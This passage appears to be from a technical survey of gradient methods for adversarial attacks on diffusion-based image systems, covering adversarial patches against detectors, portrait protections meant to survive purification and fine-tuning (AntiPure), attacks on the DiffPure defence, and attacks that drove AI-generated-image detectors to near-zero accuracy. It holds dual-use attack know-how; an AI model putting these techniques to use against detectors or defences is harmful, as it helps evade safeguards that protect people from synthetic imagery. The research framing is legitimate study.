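The original program ran the generator forward and backward for every batch of 12 photographs. The revised program generates the patch once, sums the detector's gradients over all 614 photographs, and backpropagates the total through the generator once. Throughput rose from 1.01 to 30.94 photographs per second.

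These rates correspond to 11.9 seconds per update before the change and 19.8 seconds after it. If each photograph adds a fixed amount of time, the generator takes about 11.7 seconds per update and each photograph takes 0.013. Each update now takes longer, so the attack doesn't finish 30 times sooner. But each update also uses 51 times as many photographs, which makes its gradient much less noisy. Whether that is worth having fewer updates depends on how much the gradient varies between photographs.

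This shortcut works for patches because the sampler is deterministic and all the variation comes after it. Someone testing DiffPure cannot use it to average over random runs, because the randomness is inside DiffPure's sampler, so every run follows its own path and needs its own gradient pass.

### Portraits meant to survive purification

Protective perturbations reverse the usual roles. The owner of a portrait is the attacker, and the opponent purifies the portrait before fine-tuning an image generator on it.

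Yang and colleagues avoided the full gradient through both stages because of the memory and time it needs. They cite up to 25 GB of memory to backpropagate directly through five denoising steps, and note that the adjoint method reduces the memory but not the running time. In their main experiments, the purifier makes 40 short passes that each start at step 10 of a 1,000-step schedule. If each pass takes all ten steps, the full gradient runs through 400 network calls before it reaches the fine-tuning.

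The loss of the single-step method AntiPure has three parts. The first is the network's error in predicting the noise. The second rewards fine-grained patterns in the clean image that the network predicts, because purifiers control fine detail less tightly than overall structure. The third rewards inputs for which the network gives similar outputs at the correct noise level and at a wrong one, so that it no longer adapts its denoising to the level.

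Yang and colleagues altered portraits of 50 people from each of two collections, purified them and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the results. They then used a face recogniser to score how closely the generated faces resembled the real person, with lower scores meaning better protection. The budget of 16/255 applies to pixels scaled from −1 to 1, so it equals the eight brightness levels usual in CIFAR-10 tests.

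| Facial similarity after purification and fine-tuning | CelebA-HQ | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four earlier protections | 0.642 | 0.592 |
| AntiPure, noise-prediction error only | 0.629 | 0.596 |
| AntiPure, all three parts | 0.611 | 0.548 |

The improvement is consistent but small, and Yang and colleagues say that purified portraits keep enough structure for the generator to learn the person's identity. In a separate test on CelebA-HQ, more purification weakened the best earlier protection, whose similarity score rose from 0.602 after ten passes to 0.639 after 40, while AntiPure's score fell from 0.636 to 0.599. Unprotected portraits scored 0.694, but they had not gone through the purifier, which may account for part of the difference.

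They also argue that a full-gradient attack would be unpromising, because a purifier's outputs vary randomly by far more than the size of a small perturbation. As evidence, they show that purified clean and attacked images overlap on a two-dimensional map. But they made the attacked images by optimising against the network's training loss, without any gradient through the purifier. They also cite an earlier full-gradient attempt that used DDIM to save memory and reportedly failed. This is stronger evidence, although that attack may have failed because its gradient was faulty.

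### When the attacker runs the sampler

In most of these attacks the adjoint method is easier to justify than in a purifier test, because the attacker can change the sampler to suit the gradient. *Differentiate the Solver, Not the Equation* (2026) illustrates the underlying condition in physics simulation, where an adjoint derived from the equation is accurate only once the solver has converged, while differentiating the solver's own operations is exact at any stage. An attacker who owns the generator can take smaller steps until the two gradients agree, but a tester who changed DiffPure's steps in this way would be testing a different defence.

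An attacker who controls the sampler can also get exact gradients from a reversible solver, because the attacker generates samples with that same solver. The reversible Heun method is a poor choice because it is unstable, but *Greed is Good* points to newer reversible solvers that stay stable over a wider range of equations. *Rex* builds reversible solvers for diffusion models. They can reach any order of accuracy on the deterministic equation and can adapt their step sizes. For stochastic samplers, they recover the starting noise exactly without storing the whole noise path.

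The adjoint method is not necessarily the best default. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) describes it as using little memory but a lot of computation, with checkpointing as the middle ground. Most of the samplers here take 20 to 50 steps, so storing every state is easy.

| Task | Who sets the sampler | Suitable gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a purifier | defender | one-step recomputation |
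| Optimising noise, prompt or weights, fixed steps | attacker | one-step recomputation, adding up each step's contribution for the prompt and weights |
| The same with an adaptive library solver | attacker | adjoint method in the variables $y$ and $\rho$, or a reversible solver |
| Patch for many photographs | attacker | sum the detector's gradients, then one pass through the generator |
| Portrait that must survive purification and fine-tuning | opponent | single-step loss, checked on the full pipeline |

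An approximate gradient can be enough even when the attacker does not set the solver. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) used adjoint gradients to attack detectors of AI-generated images and reduced the detectors' accuracy to nearly zero. If the attack had failed, the result would have been ambiguous.

The attacker's choice of generator and solver also depends on what the target accepts. An attacker who submits finished pictures can use any generator and solver, but one who must submit starting noise or a prompt embedding to another party's generator needs the derivative of that generator's own steps, as a tester of DiffPure does.
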